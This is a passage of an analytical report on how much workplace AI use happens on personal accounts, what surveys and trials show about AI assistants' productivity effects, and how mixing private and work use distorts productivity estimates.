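The 45.6% of private use that takes place on enterprise plans is only about 6% of all minutes, or roughly a tenth of the time on those plans. The share is high mainly because people spend so much time on enterprise plans. Private use of a tenth is compatible with the Copilot Chat study, whose 2% covered only informal or recreational prompts.

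The 64.5% also does not describe personal accounts in general. Harmonic's software records an account's use only on monitored devices, usually work computers and probably during working hours. On those devices, 60.6% of the time on ChatGPT's free plan was work, compared with about a quarter of free-plan messages in OpenAI's worldwide data. The share also varied by product, from 80.2% for the free Copilot to 40.5% for the free Gemini. Harmonic attributes the Gemini figure to Google building Gemini into its Chrome browser. It is also unclear how Harmonic knew which plan a personal account was on. It says it took this from the providers' reporting tools for enterprises, which would not normally cover accounts that no enterprise manages.

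### A defensible range

Cyberhaven and LayerX counted private questions as well as work on personal accounts, so their percentages overstate how much work goes through unmanaged accounts. The last column below makes a rough correction based on Harmonic's results, assuming that 64.5% of use on personal accounts and 90% of use on managed accounts is work.

| Source | Unit | Share of all use outside managed accounts | Estimated share of work use |
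|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security, 2026 | Minutes | Not published | 15–39% |
| Cyberhaven, ChatGPT only | "Usage" | 32% | 25% |
| Akamai, personal identities | Conversations | 47% | 39% |
| Akamai, adding personal licences on work email | Conversations | 55% | 46% |

At companies that monitor their staff, and on the devices those companies can see, a defensible range for the share of AI work done on personal accounts is therefore about 15% to 45%. An older figure, based on data from July to September 2025, is lower. Harmonic's chief executive complained in a press release of "12% use of personal accounts" (Harmonic Security, 2025), but it is unclear from the quotation what the 12% is a share of.

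Netskope's 47% and Verizon's 67% don't belong in the table because they are percentages of people. Someone who opened a personal account once counts as much as someone who used one all day, and AI use is very uneven. In LayerX's data, the average user had 36 conversations, but half had 12 or fewer and the top 5% had at least 144. These percentages can therefore be high even if little work goes through personal accounts, or low even if a few heavy users do most of their work there.

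The range leaves out work on private phones and home computers, which could raise it considerably, and firms with no managed accounts, like the small design studio. The share is probably higher across the whole workforce than at monitored companies. The Epoch AI survey's estimate of at least half suggests the same, although it counts people rather than the amount of work.

### Hidden use and forbidden use

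The accounting firm Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026, asking about hidden use and forbidden use separately. It plans to repeat the survey every six months (Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*). According to Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, 63% had used generative AI for work. The survey found that 46% used free tools, 34% used outside tools that their employer paid for, and 17% used in-house tools. It also found that 31% used generative AI without their employer's knowledge, and that 17% paid for at least one tool themselves, spending £958 million in total.

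TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* gives the 31% as a share of generative AI users, and EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* does the same with the 17%. Woollacott's wording suggests that both figures refer to all workers, but the numbers support the other two articles. EconoTimes reports that 3,562 respondents either paid for a tool or used one that might not be approved, which is fewer than 17% of 25,000 people (4,250). So about 20% of UK workers used AI without their employer's knowledge, and about 11% paid for it.

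Almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal. About twice that share had used AI without their employer knowing, so many of them were probably not hiding anything and had just never discussed it with anyone.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. TechRound reports Microsoft's finding that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and that 51% did so every week. That 71% is higher than the 63% in Deloitte's survey who had used generative AI for work at all, even though Microsoft published its figure in October 2025, when AI use was presumably lower than in the summer of 2026. The two samples must differ greatly. Microsoft also sells a workplace assistant, so it benefits if employers think the use of other tools is out of control.

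PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 66% of office staff who had ever used AI for their jobs had used tools they believed company policy did not allow, although the title applies the figure to all office professionals. PagerDuty sells software for running IT systems. Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office staff for the company in April 2026, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. All worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Among the 66%, almost half (48%) also said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. It is hard to believe that large companies discipline unauthorised AI use so often, so some respondents may have understood the questions very broadly.

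Deloitte's "almost one in ten" is equivalent to about 15% of UK workers who use AI, compared with PagerDuty's 66%. Part of the gap may arise because large companies probably have more rules to break, and because PagerDuty's respondents only had to believe that the tool was not allowed. Deloitte's figure is the better guide to the UK because its sample is 20 times as large and covers all kinds of employer.

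### Why people use their own accounts

Many workers have no company tool. In Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026), 65% of employees used free tools or paid for one themselves, and 35% had an employer who paid. Even among workers who had generative AI available at work, 43% admitted using unapproved tools as well, according to a Deloitte study (2025).

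Some workers find their company's tool inadequate. Among Deloitte's 3,562 UK respondents who paid for a tool or used a possibly unapproved one, 21% said it performed better than the company's, 14% said it was essential to their job but their employer would not fund it, and 16% thought it could help them get promoted. Respondents could choose several answers. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of approved tools.

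Habit is probably at least as important, because most people first used these assistants at home. Of the PagerDuty respondents who had used AI for work, 89% had started using an AI tool at work after using it in their private lives. Harmonic notes that a personal account is often already open in the browser, with the user's earlier chats in it. TechRadar, reporting on the same research, adds that company tools can be awkward to log in to. That is a plausible reason, but Harmonic observed what people did without asking them why, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the reasons people gave themselves.

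Time pressure may make unauthorised AI tools more tempting. In a survey of more than 5,000 professionals by SThree, a recruitment company for technical staff, 39% of UK respondents said they depended on such tools to speed up their tasks. TechRound reports that 17% would struggle to meet deadlines without them, and that 81% of UK tech workers said they understood the dangers.

Fear explains why people hide their AI use better than it explains why they use AI. In Deloitte's survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. When PagerDuty asked AI users why they would hide their use, 33% named scrutiny from managers or leaders. AI use is easier to hide on a personal account. The rules are also often unclear. Half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey had received no formal guidance or training, and 29% of those in PagerDuty's would hide their use because they were unsure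 whether it was allowed.

Employees who are unsure whether they may use AI for work could ask, but they might be refused. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% of respondents said they would rather use it without telling anyone than risk being told they can't. The share was 46% among senior leaders, who presumably have the most influence over the rules.

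## Do AI assistants make people more productive at work?

People who use an assistant secretly rather than risk being refused permission presumably think it helps them. It does help with many single tasks, but researchers find smaller gains when they study larger units of work. An assistant can cut the time a writing task takes by 40%, but office workers with such tools save about 3% of their working week, and their firms' revenue per employee barely changes.

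Productivity is output per hour of work. When an AI assistant saves a worker time, productivity rises if she uses that time to do more or better work, or if she stops earlier and records fewer hours. If she does neither, her day is easier, which she may value a lot, but her firm's productivity stays the same.

### Single tasks

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested chatbots and code completion on short, well-defined work. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's study, professionals who could use ChatGPT finished writing tasks in roughly 40% less time and wrote better texts, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff at a large software firm became 14–15% more productive with an AI assistant, and novices gained 34%. Programmers in a trial of GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as they typed, finished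 56% faster. In later field experiments, other programmers produced 26% more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports all of these figures except the 40%. None of the tools tested was an agent that carries out a job by itself.

Novices may gain most because the assistant gives them knowledge that experienced colleagues already have. Experts have less to gain, and an assistant can hinder them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Staff with an assistant answered faster, but the assistant seems to have disrupted the best performers' routines.

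The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 real tasks. Most developers who could use AI chose Cursor Pro, a commercial code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 2% to 39% longer.

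The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. For example, if a task took a developer 119 minutes with AI, they would have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI, when it would actually have taken about 100.

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

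METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because it had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand, so the average left out tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken, since they did other work while they waited.

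The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025. METR believes that AI probably speeds up experienced developers now, though it cannot say by how much. These developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence of a speedup, but weaker than it looks, because people also keep tools they enjoy. One developer who hesitated to join wrote, "I really like using AI!" The second experiment did not retest how well developers judge their own speed. Their misjudgement in the first is a reason for caution with every survey that asks workers how much time they save.

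### Agents: far more code, somewhat more software

The most informative 2026 results on agents come from programming, where each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied data on which developers used which tools.

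The developers chose when to adopt a tool, so this was not an experiment. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI, to check that the method did not produce false gains. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

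| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions given to users) | 1.3 times |

These developers wrote 17 times as much code but released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages of the work, where people must still review the code, combine it and decide to publish it. In their model, each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort, and neither input is a good substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where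 A is the work that AI passes on and H is human effort. If both start at 1 and A grows without limit while H stays the same, Y rises by at most 26%.

The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from the middle of 2025, and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four marketplaces the researchers checked. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, where an employer would look for a gain.

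This study supersedes the early coding trials and METR's first trial as evidence of how much code people produce with AI. The 30% rise in releases is much closer to the older results and is the better guide to what employers get.

Outside programming, the evidence on agents mostly concerns how much people use them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's Codex, which people also use for documents and data analysis. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and the others were paid contractors. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens (the small units of text that models write) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens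 measure how much a model wrote, and as with lines of code, most of that increase could be discarded before it reaches a client.

Agents were also still rare on personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users on individual plans had used Codex in the four weeks before 11 June 2026, compared with 17.3% on organisational plans. The share with some kind of agent is probably higher now that OpenAI has added its dots to the Plus plan, but until then evidence about chatbots was more relevant to most people with a personal account.

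### Whole jobs

An AI assistant helps with only some of the tasks in a job. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on whole working weeks at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the 7,137 office workers in the study received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an assistant to email, meetings and documents. Microsoft recorded the workers' activity in its programs for six months and employed three of the four researchers.

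| Per worker and week | Before | Effect of having a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours (0.2) | −3.6 hours (0.4) |
| Time in Teams video meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours (0.05) | +0.2 hours (0.1) |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 (0.02) | +0.07 (0.05) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so only the fall in email time is clearly real. Workers answered about as many email conversations as before in less time, and had longer stretches without email. They did not complete measurably more documents, but documents that several people had worked on were finished sooner.

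The figure people are most likely to quote, a saving of 3.6 hours a week or 31% of email time, applies to workers who became regular users because they got a licence, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. By the table's numbers, these were a little over a third of those who got a licence. The method assumes that Copilot did nothing for people who used it less often, so if they saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high. An employer who buys a licence for everybody can expect an average saving nearer 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week. That average could be too low as a measure of AI in general, since workers without a licence could use ChatGPT on their own.

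Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening meetings requires other people's agreement, and the typical worker with a licence had only one close colleague who also had one. Use also varied widely between firms. Licence holders used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. These results come from the product's first year, so the hours saved are weak evidence of how much time current versions save.

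Surveys are more up to date. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the reported savings equaled 1.4% of all working hours, including those of people who did not use AI. The share rose to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the newest wave (FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). In that wave, 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, and AI had assisted 6.3% of all working hours (The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*).

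Dividing the 2.2% by the 39.2% gives a saving of about 5.5% per user, if users work average hours. In November 2024 it was 5.4%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The total saving has therefore grown almost entirely because more people use AI, which is surprising given how much the tools improved. Perhaps people who started later use it for less of their work. The questionnaire may also miss gains, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone whose agent saved her two full days would give the same answer as someone who saved five hours.

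### Pay and hours in Denmark

METR's trial makes self-reports hard to trust, so it helps to compare them with records that workers do not fill in themselves. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, then linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots affect strongly, such as accounting, marketing and teaching, and used whatever chatbot they or their employer had chosen.

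People who used chatbots earned 9% more than similar non-users where employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% more elsewhere, but they already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, the pay and recorded hours of the two groups have moved together, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported saving more than an hour a day. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%.

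Workers used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Those shares were 76% and 18% with encouragement alone, and 93% and 28% with all three measures. Workers at encouraging workplaces also reported larger benefits, but employment and employees' pay at those workplaces changed no differently than elsewhere.

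Output may still have risen. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check sales, and an employer may keep a gain for itself. The gain may also have gone into other work. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% on breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking its output or complying with rules about it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly because their students used them.

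The one clear change was that people who used chatbots had moved into new occupations more often. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish employees, but there were too few of them to change the average.

### From a saved hour to more output

Suppose Hanneke, the employee from the packaging manufacturer, spends 10 of her 40 weekly hours writing to clients, and an assistant saves her 40% of the time on each text, as in the early writing experiment. Apart from that 40% and the share of users in the last step, which comes from the US survey, the numbers in this calculation are invented.

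| Step | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Writing to clients | 10.0 |
| Of which she uses the assistant for 60% | 6.0 |
| Time saved at 40% | 2.4 |
| After 0.8 hours of extra checking and correcting | 1.6 |
| After 0.4 hours lost waiting for colleagues | 1.2 |
| Of which two-thirds goes into more client work | 0.8 |

Hanneke produces 0.8 hours' worth of extra work in a 40-hour week, a gain of 2%. If 39% of the firm's staff gain as much as she does and the rest gain nothing, the firm's output per hour rises by about 0.8%.

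The time an assistant saves overall depends most on the share of work it is used for. Even a tool that wrote all of Hanneke's letters instantly and perfectly would free only a quarter of her week. In the US survey, people used AI in 6.3% of all work hours, for work that would otherwise have taken about 8.5%. AI cut the time spent on that work by roughly a quarter, close to what the early experiments found, but saved only 2.2% of total hours because the assisted share was so small.

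Checking takes more effort at work than in an experiment because mistakes have consequences. Participants don't have to deal with a client after handing in their text, but Hanneke does if the assistant has promised a delivery date that the factory can't meet. Waiting matters too, because a letter that is ready on Monday still goes out on Thursday if the sales manager approves prices on Thursdays. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for the steps where people spend too much of their time and see how AI could help there. For Hanneke's firm, that might mean speeding up price approvals before buying a better writing tool.

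Hanneke partly controls the last step in the table, turning free time into output. She could answer another client, polish a letter that was already good enough, or leave on time. Her employer would count only the extra client as output, although careful letters may also bring in orders.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the time a tool saves can more than double the extra work someone gets done. If an agent saved Hanneke 80% instead of 40%, and checking and waiting took no longer than before, she would gain 2.4 hours of extra client work, three times as much as she does now. In practice she would probably have more to check. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in software, where each generation of tools raised releases, but by far less than it raised the amount of code.

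A calculation based on time also leaves out quality. An assistant could help the firm answer clients it used to neglect, or offer something new, and sales would then rise even if no one saved any time.

### What executives report

Most executives say AI has not yet affected their firm's productivity. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. Staff for the American and British surveys recruited executives by telephone and verified their identities, which makes the sample better than most online panels. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years,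 and American executives expected 2.25%.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) use a late-2025 survey of 734 US financial executives to estimate that AI raised revenue per employee by only about 0.6% in 2025. The gains were largest in finance and highly skilled services, and firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers gained more reliably than firms that used it to cut labour costs. This fits the objection that time saved captures only part of AI's effect on productivity.

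The executives also thought that AI had raised output per worker by 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones, which is more than their revenue figures imply. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that revenue will rise to match later, but the executives might equally be overrating the tools, as the developers in METR's study did. Both percentages are rough because respondents chose from bands such as 1% to 5% and the researchers used the midpoint, so a 1% gain counted as 3%.

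Neither survey provides much evidence about agents, because the responses were collected by January 2026 and the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between then and June. Most firms had also invested very little in AI. The median large firm in the American survey planned to spend $258 per employee on it in 2026.

### National statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Humlum and Vestergaard think AI may be at a similar stage. Firms first spend time on training, new rules and reorganisation, which adds working hours but not sales, and any return comes later. In their survey, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks consisted of fitting chatbots into the workplace.

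Quality Digest reports an estimate from the US survey that AI saved 1.6% of all working hours nationally in early 2025. In a standard economic model, that would have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Measured productivity growth rose from 1.43% a year in 2015–2019 to 2.16% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025. The extra growth adds up to nearly 2%, so AI could in principle explain most of it, but the years before the pandemic were unusually weak. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, and growth since late 2022 has not been faster than that.

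Productivity growth was stronger in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate first estimated at 3.6%. The official release did not include a reason for the increase (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The December revision raised the quarterly rate to 4.9% and the rise over the year to 2.4% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

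In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of working hours that Americans said AI saved them rose by about 0.36 percentage points. If they had turned all of that time into output, it would account for about a seventh of the year's 2.4% growth. A revision to the national figures changed that growth by 0.3 points, so a contribution of the size workers report would be almost impossible to detect in them.

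## How does mixed use distort claims about productivity?

When productivity gains from AI are too small to show up in national statistics, people look for them in providers' logs, employers' licence counts, workplace trials and workers' own reports. All four can mislead when people use the same assistants for work and private life. Some errors exaggerate AI's effect and others hide it, so no single correction fixes the figures.

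### Private conversations timed as professional work

In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, nearly doubling the long-run rate. The estimate starts from a million conversations on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans during one week in November 2025.

For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a professional would need for the task without AI, and how long the user and Claude took together. Anthropic matched the conversations to occupational tasks in O*NET. The gain for each task is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first time to the second. Anthropic weighted each gain by the share of an occupation's working time spent on the task and by that occupation's share of all US wages.

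If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 12, the gain is ln(60/12), or about 1.6. If the task takes a tenth of the time in an occupation that earns 1% of all wages, the speedup adds 1.6 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.16%, to national productivity. Anthropic adds up these amounts and spreads the total over ten years, assuming that everyone who does these tasks will use AI for them by then.

Only 46% of these conversations were about work, and Anthropic does not mention removing the rest before calculating the gain. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) stated in its June report that it used only work conversations to compare computing costs with wages. The 1.8-point gain therefore very probably includes non-work conversations, such as those about students' essays or holiday plans.

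Private conversations help decide which tasks count as ones that AI speeds up, though they don't inflate the figure in proportion to their number, because the weights come from wages. In an earlier version of the study, based on 100,000 conversations, Anthropic's examples included selecting investments as a management task and planning menu items as a food preparation task. Conversations about choosing a pension fund or planning next week's dinners could easily end up in those categories. Homework raises the same problem. Educational tasks made up 16% of conversations on Claude.ai but 4% of requests through Anthropic's interface for developers, and Anthropic links the difference partly to coursework. In the earlier study, secondary-school teachers accounted for about 3% of the total productivity gain, but some of the hours saved may have been their pupils'.

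The estimate depends heavily on how many tasks are included. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample. At the average mix of work and personal use, 92 of those 200 would be for work, so personal use could push a task over the threshold. When tasks with as few as 15 conversations were included, the estimate rose to roughly 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the earlier study's 1.8 points, so matching that figure does not independently confirm it.

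Private conversations also affect the estimated speed-up for each task, possibly in the opposite direction. Claude estimated that requests about managing personal life would take someone 1.8 hours alone, compared with 3.3 hours for software requests, and that both took about 15 minutes with its help. On those figures, the speed-up was about 7 times for personal requests and 13 times for software requests, so mixing the two would lower the average speed-up. A professional's time is also an odd measure for personal requests, because few people would have hired anyone to do them, and Claude judged that users could have managed 96% of them alone.

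As a rough check, the developer data, which were 74% work, also gave 1.8 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers' requests cover fewer kinds of task and show larger speed-ups. Anthropic says these two differences roughly cancel out, so they could hide an effect of private use. Repeating the calculation with work conversations alone would settle the question, and Anthropic already has the labels to do it.

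Other assumptions probably matter more. When Anthropic multiplied the savings by the rate at which Claude seemed to complete each task successfully, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for developers. When it also assumed that the tasks in a job are poor substitutes for one another, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6. All these estimates are projections of what might follow if everyone used the AI of 2025, rather than measured gains.

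### Counting licences

An employer that measures AI use by the number of licences it has bought misses everyone who uses a personal account for work. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, 500 of whom already use their own assistants for work. It then buys 400 licences and gives 300 to these existing users and 100 to people who have never used AI.

The firm has gone from no licences to 400, but from 500 AI users to only 600. If AI raises each user's output by 2%, it raised the firm's output by 1% before the purchase and 1.2% after it. A manager who multiplies 400 licences by 2% would credit the purchase with 0.8%, four times its real contribution of 0.2%.

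The same mistake can make AI look useless. A manager who expects 0.8% more output than last year and finds only 0.2% may conclude that the tools don't work, even though the firm was already getting most of the benefit before it bought licences. Apart from productivity, the licences could still be worth buying to keep clients' data out of personal accounts.

### When the comparison group uses AI too

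A trial that gives some workers an assistant at random, and compares their output with that of the others, avoids many of these problems. But the others may well have an assistant on their phones. If AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, then:

measured difference = true effect × (share using AI in the treated group − share using AI in the comparison group)

If AI raises its users' output by 10%, and 90% of workers with a licence and 40% of those without one use it, a trial comparing the two groups would measure a gain of 10% × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5%. The 40% is realistic, since about that share of employed Americans use AI for work in a given week.

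The right figure for an employer deciding whether to buy licences is 5%, because that is what the licences would add at a firm where many people already use AI. The effect of AI on someone who uses it is twice as large.

Dividing the measured difference by the gap in use gives the true effect, since 5% / 0.5 = 10%. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. It works only if licences are assigned at random, affect output only by getting people to use AI, and don't lead anyone to stop using it. It also requires that licensed workers don't pass on their gains, for example by drafting letters for colleagues in the comparison group, and that researchers count AI use on every kind of account.

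The table shows the example above and three variations. In all four, 90% of the licensed group and 40% of the comparison group use some assistant.

| Situation | Trial shows | After division | True effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 10%, researchers count all AI use | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Everyone gains 10%, researchers count only licensed use (90% against 0%) | 5.0% | 5.6% | 10% |
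| The licensed tool adds 10%, people's own tools add 6% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 10% or 6% |
| People who would use AI anyway gain 16%, the others 10% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 12.7% on average |

In the second case, the researchers divide by too large a gap because they overlook personal accounts. In the third, the licence also gives existing users a better tool. This changes their output without changing whether they use AI, so dividing by the gap gives a figure larger than the effect of either tool. In the fourth, people who would use AI anyway are in both groups and cancel out, so the estimate describes only people who started using AI because of the licence.

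Microsoft's Copilot trial probably had the second problem to some extent, because workers without a licence could use ChatGPT. Workers with and without licences would then have differed less in their use of AI than in their use of Copilot, and the effect of AI itself would have been larger than the trial suggests.

Comparisons between workplaces are even less able to detect a productivity gain. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, the share of workers who used chatbots daily was only 21 percentage points higher at workplaces with the most employer support than at those with none. If daily use raised a worker's output by 5%, output at the best-supported workplaces would be only about 1% higher. That difference is easy to miss, especially when employers who encourage AI also differ in other ways.

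### Hours nobody records

A claim about productivity depends on an accurate count of hours. Suppose an employee produces 15% more after she starts using an assistant. Her timesheet still shows 40 hours a week, but she now also spends four hours in the evenings drafting reports with the assistant on her personal account.

true productivity growth = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in hours) − 1 = 1.15 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ 4.5%

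The employer's records show a rise of 15%. The extra four hours would have raised her output by 10% even if the assistant had not made her any faster, so most of the apparent gain is unpaid overtime. The employer does get 15% more work for the same salary, but it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to AI and expect the same increase from staff whose overtime it has to pay for.

An account that works on any device makes it easier to pick up a task at home, and employers have no logs of personal accounts that might show when people use them. The work people do with Claude at night and at weekends leans towards better-paid occupations, which often pay a fixed salary regardless of hours. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), found that workers in jobs more exposed to generative AI also work longer hours. How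 far employers' productivity figures are off depends on whether they record those extra hours. The Danish payroll records, which show no change in hours among chatbot users, would also miss unpaid evening work.

Timesheets can also understate productivity gains. If an employee finishes the same work in 37 hours but her timesheet still lists 40, her recorded productivity stays the same, although her true productivity has risen by about 8%.

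### Time that workers keep

Workers may also use the time they save for themselves. Few of the Danish chatbot users said they spent it on breaks or leisure, but people may be reluctant to admit this in a survey about their work.

Some saved time comes in pieces too small to use. According to Gartner, a research and consulting company, employees at most organisations save only "small and fractured blocks of time". Five minutes between two calls is rarely enough to start another task. Only 7% of organisations in Gartner's July 2025 survey of 114 HR leaders had guidelines on what employees should do with the time they save.

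An employer may still benefit by hiring fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviewees also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, so those that tried Claude and gave up are probably missing from the sample.

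The best evidence that people turn saved time into leisure comes from home computer use. Blank, Schubert and Zhang used browsing records from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, which the media measurement company Comscore collects with their consent. They sorted websites into leisure sites and "productive" ones, such as those for education or job search. They found that households that took up ChatGPT spent far more time on leisure sites, while their time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT, stayed the same.

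To account for the many ways people who adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, the researchers measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could replace. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to take up ChatGPT later, and the researchers used that difference much as a trial uses randomly assigned licences.

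Leisure browsing rose by an estimated 150 log points, to about four and a half times its earlier length. The estimate is this large because of the same division by the gap in use. A household one standard deviation more exposed in 2021 was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. This implies that leisure browsing grew roughly 4% more in the more exposed households than in the others, and the method attributes the whole difference to the extra 2.5% who adopted. The effect of any other cause, such as a new taste for streaming, would also be multiplied by about 40, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

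Blank and colleagues also looked at what people browsed in the 30 minutes around their visits to ChatGPT, and concluded that people mostly used it for productive tasks. They could not observe what the households got done, so they inferred it from a model of how people divide their time. In the model, ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They suggest that home users may gain more than workers because home users are often novices at what they are doing.

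The data leave out phones, offline activity and leisure in the office, and people can also use a household computer for paid work, as Hanneke did in the evening. But the data suggest how an honest report of time saved can mislead. If people use a saved half-hour at work as they seem to use one at home, they will report it in surveys, but it will not show up in their employer's sales.

### Home production and consumer surplus

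Much private use of AI is home production, meaning useful unpaid activity outside the job. Suppose Hanneke used to pay an adviser €150 to do her tax return and now does it herself with a free assistant. She is better off by €150, minus the value of the evening she spends on it. Gross domestic product (GDP), which values most goods and services at the prices people pay, is €150 lower. She has become more productive at tax returns, but the gain won't appear in the national accounts or in her employer's records.

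Such cases seem common. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 27% said AI saved them the cost of services they would otherwise have bought, though it is unclear how many of those services were for personal use. Chatterji and colleagues judge that generative AI's effect outside work is similar in scale to its effect in paid work, and possibly larger.

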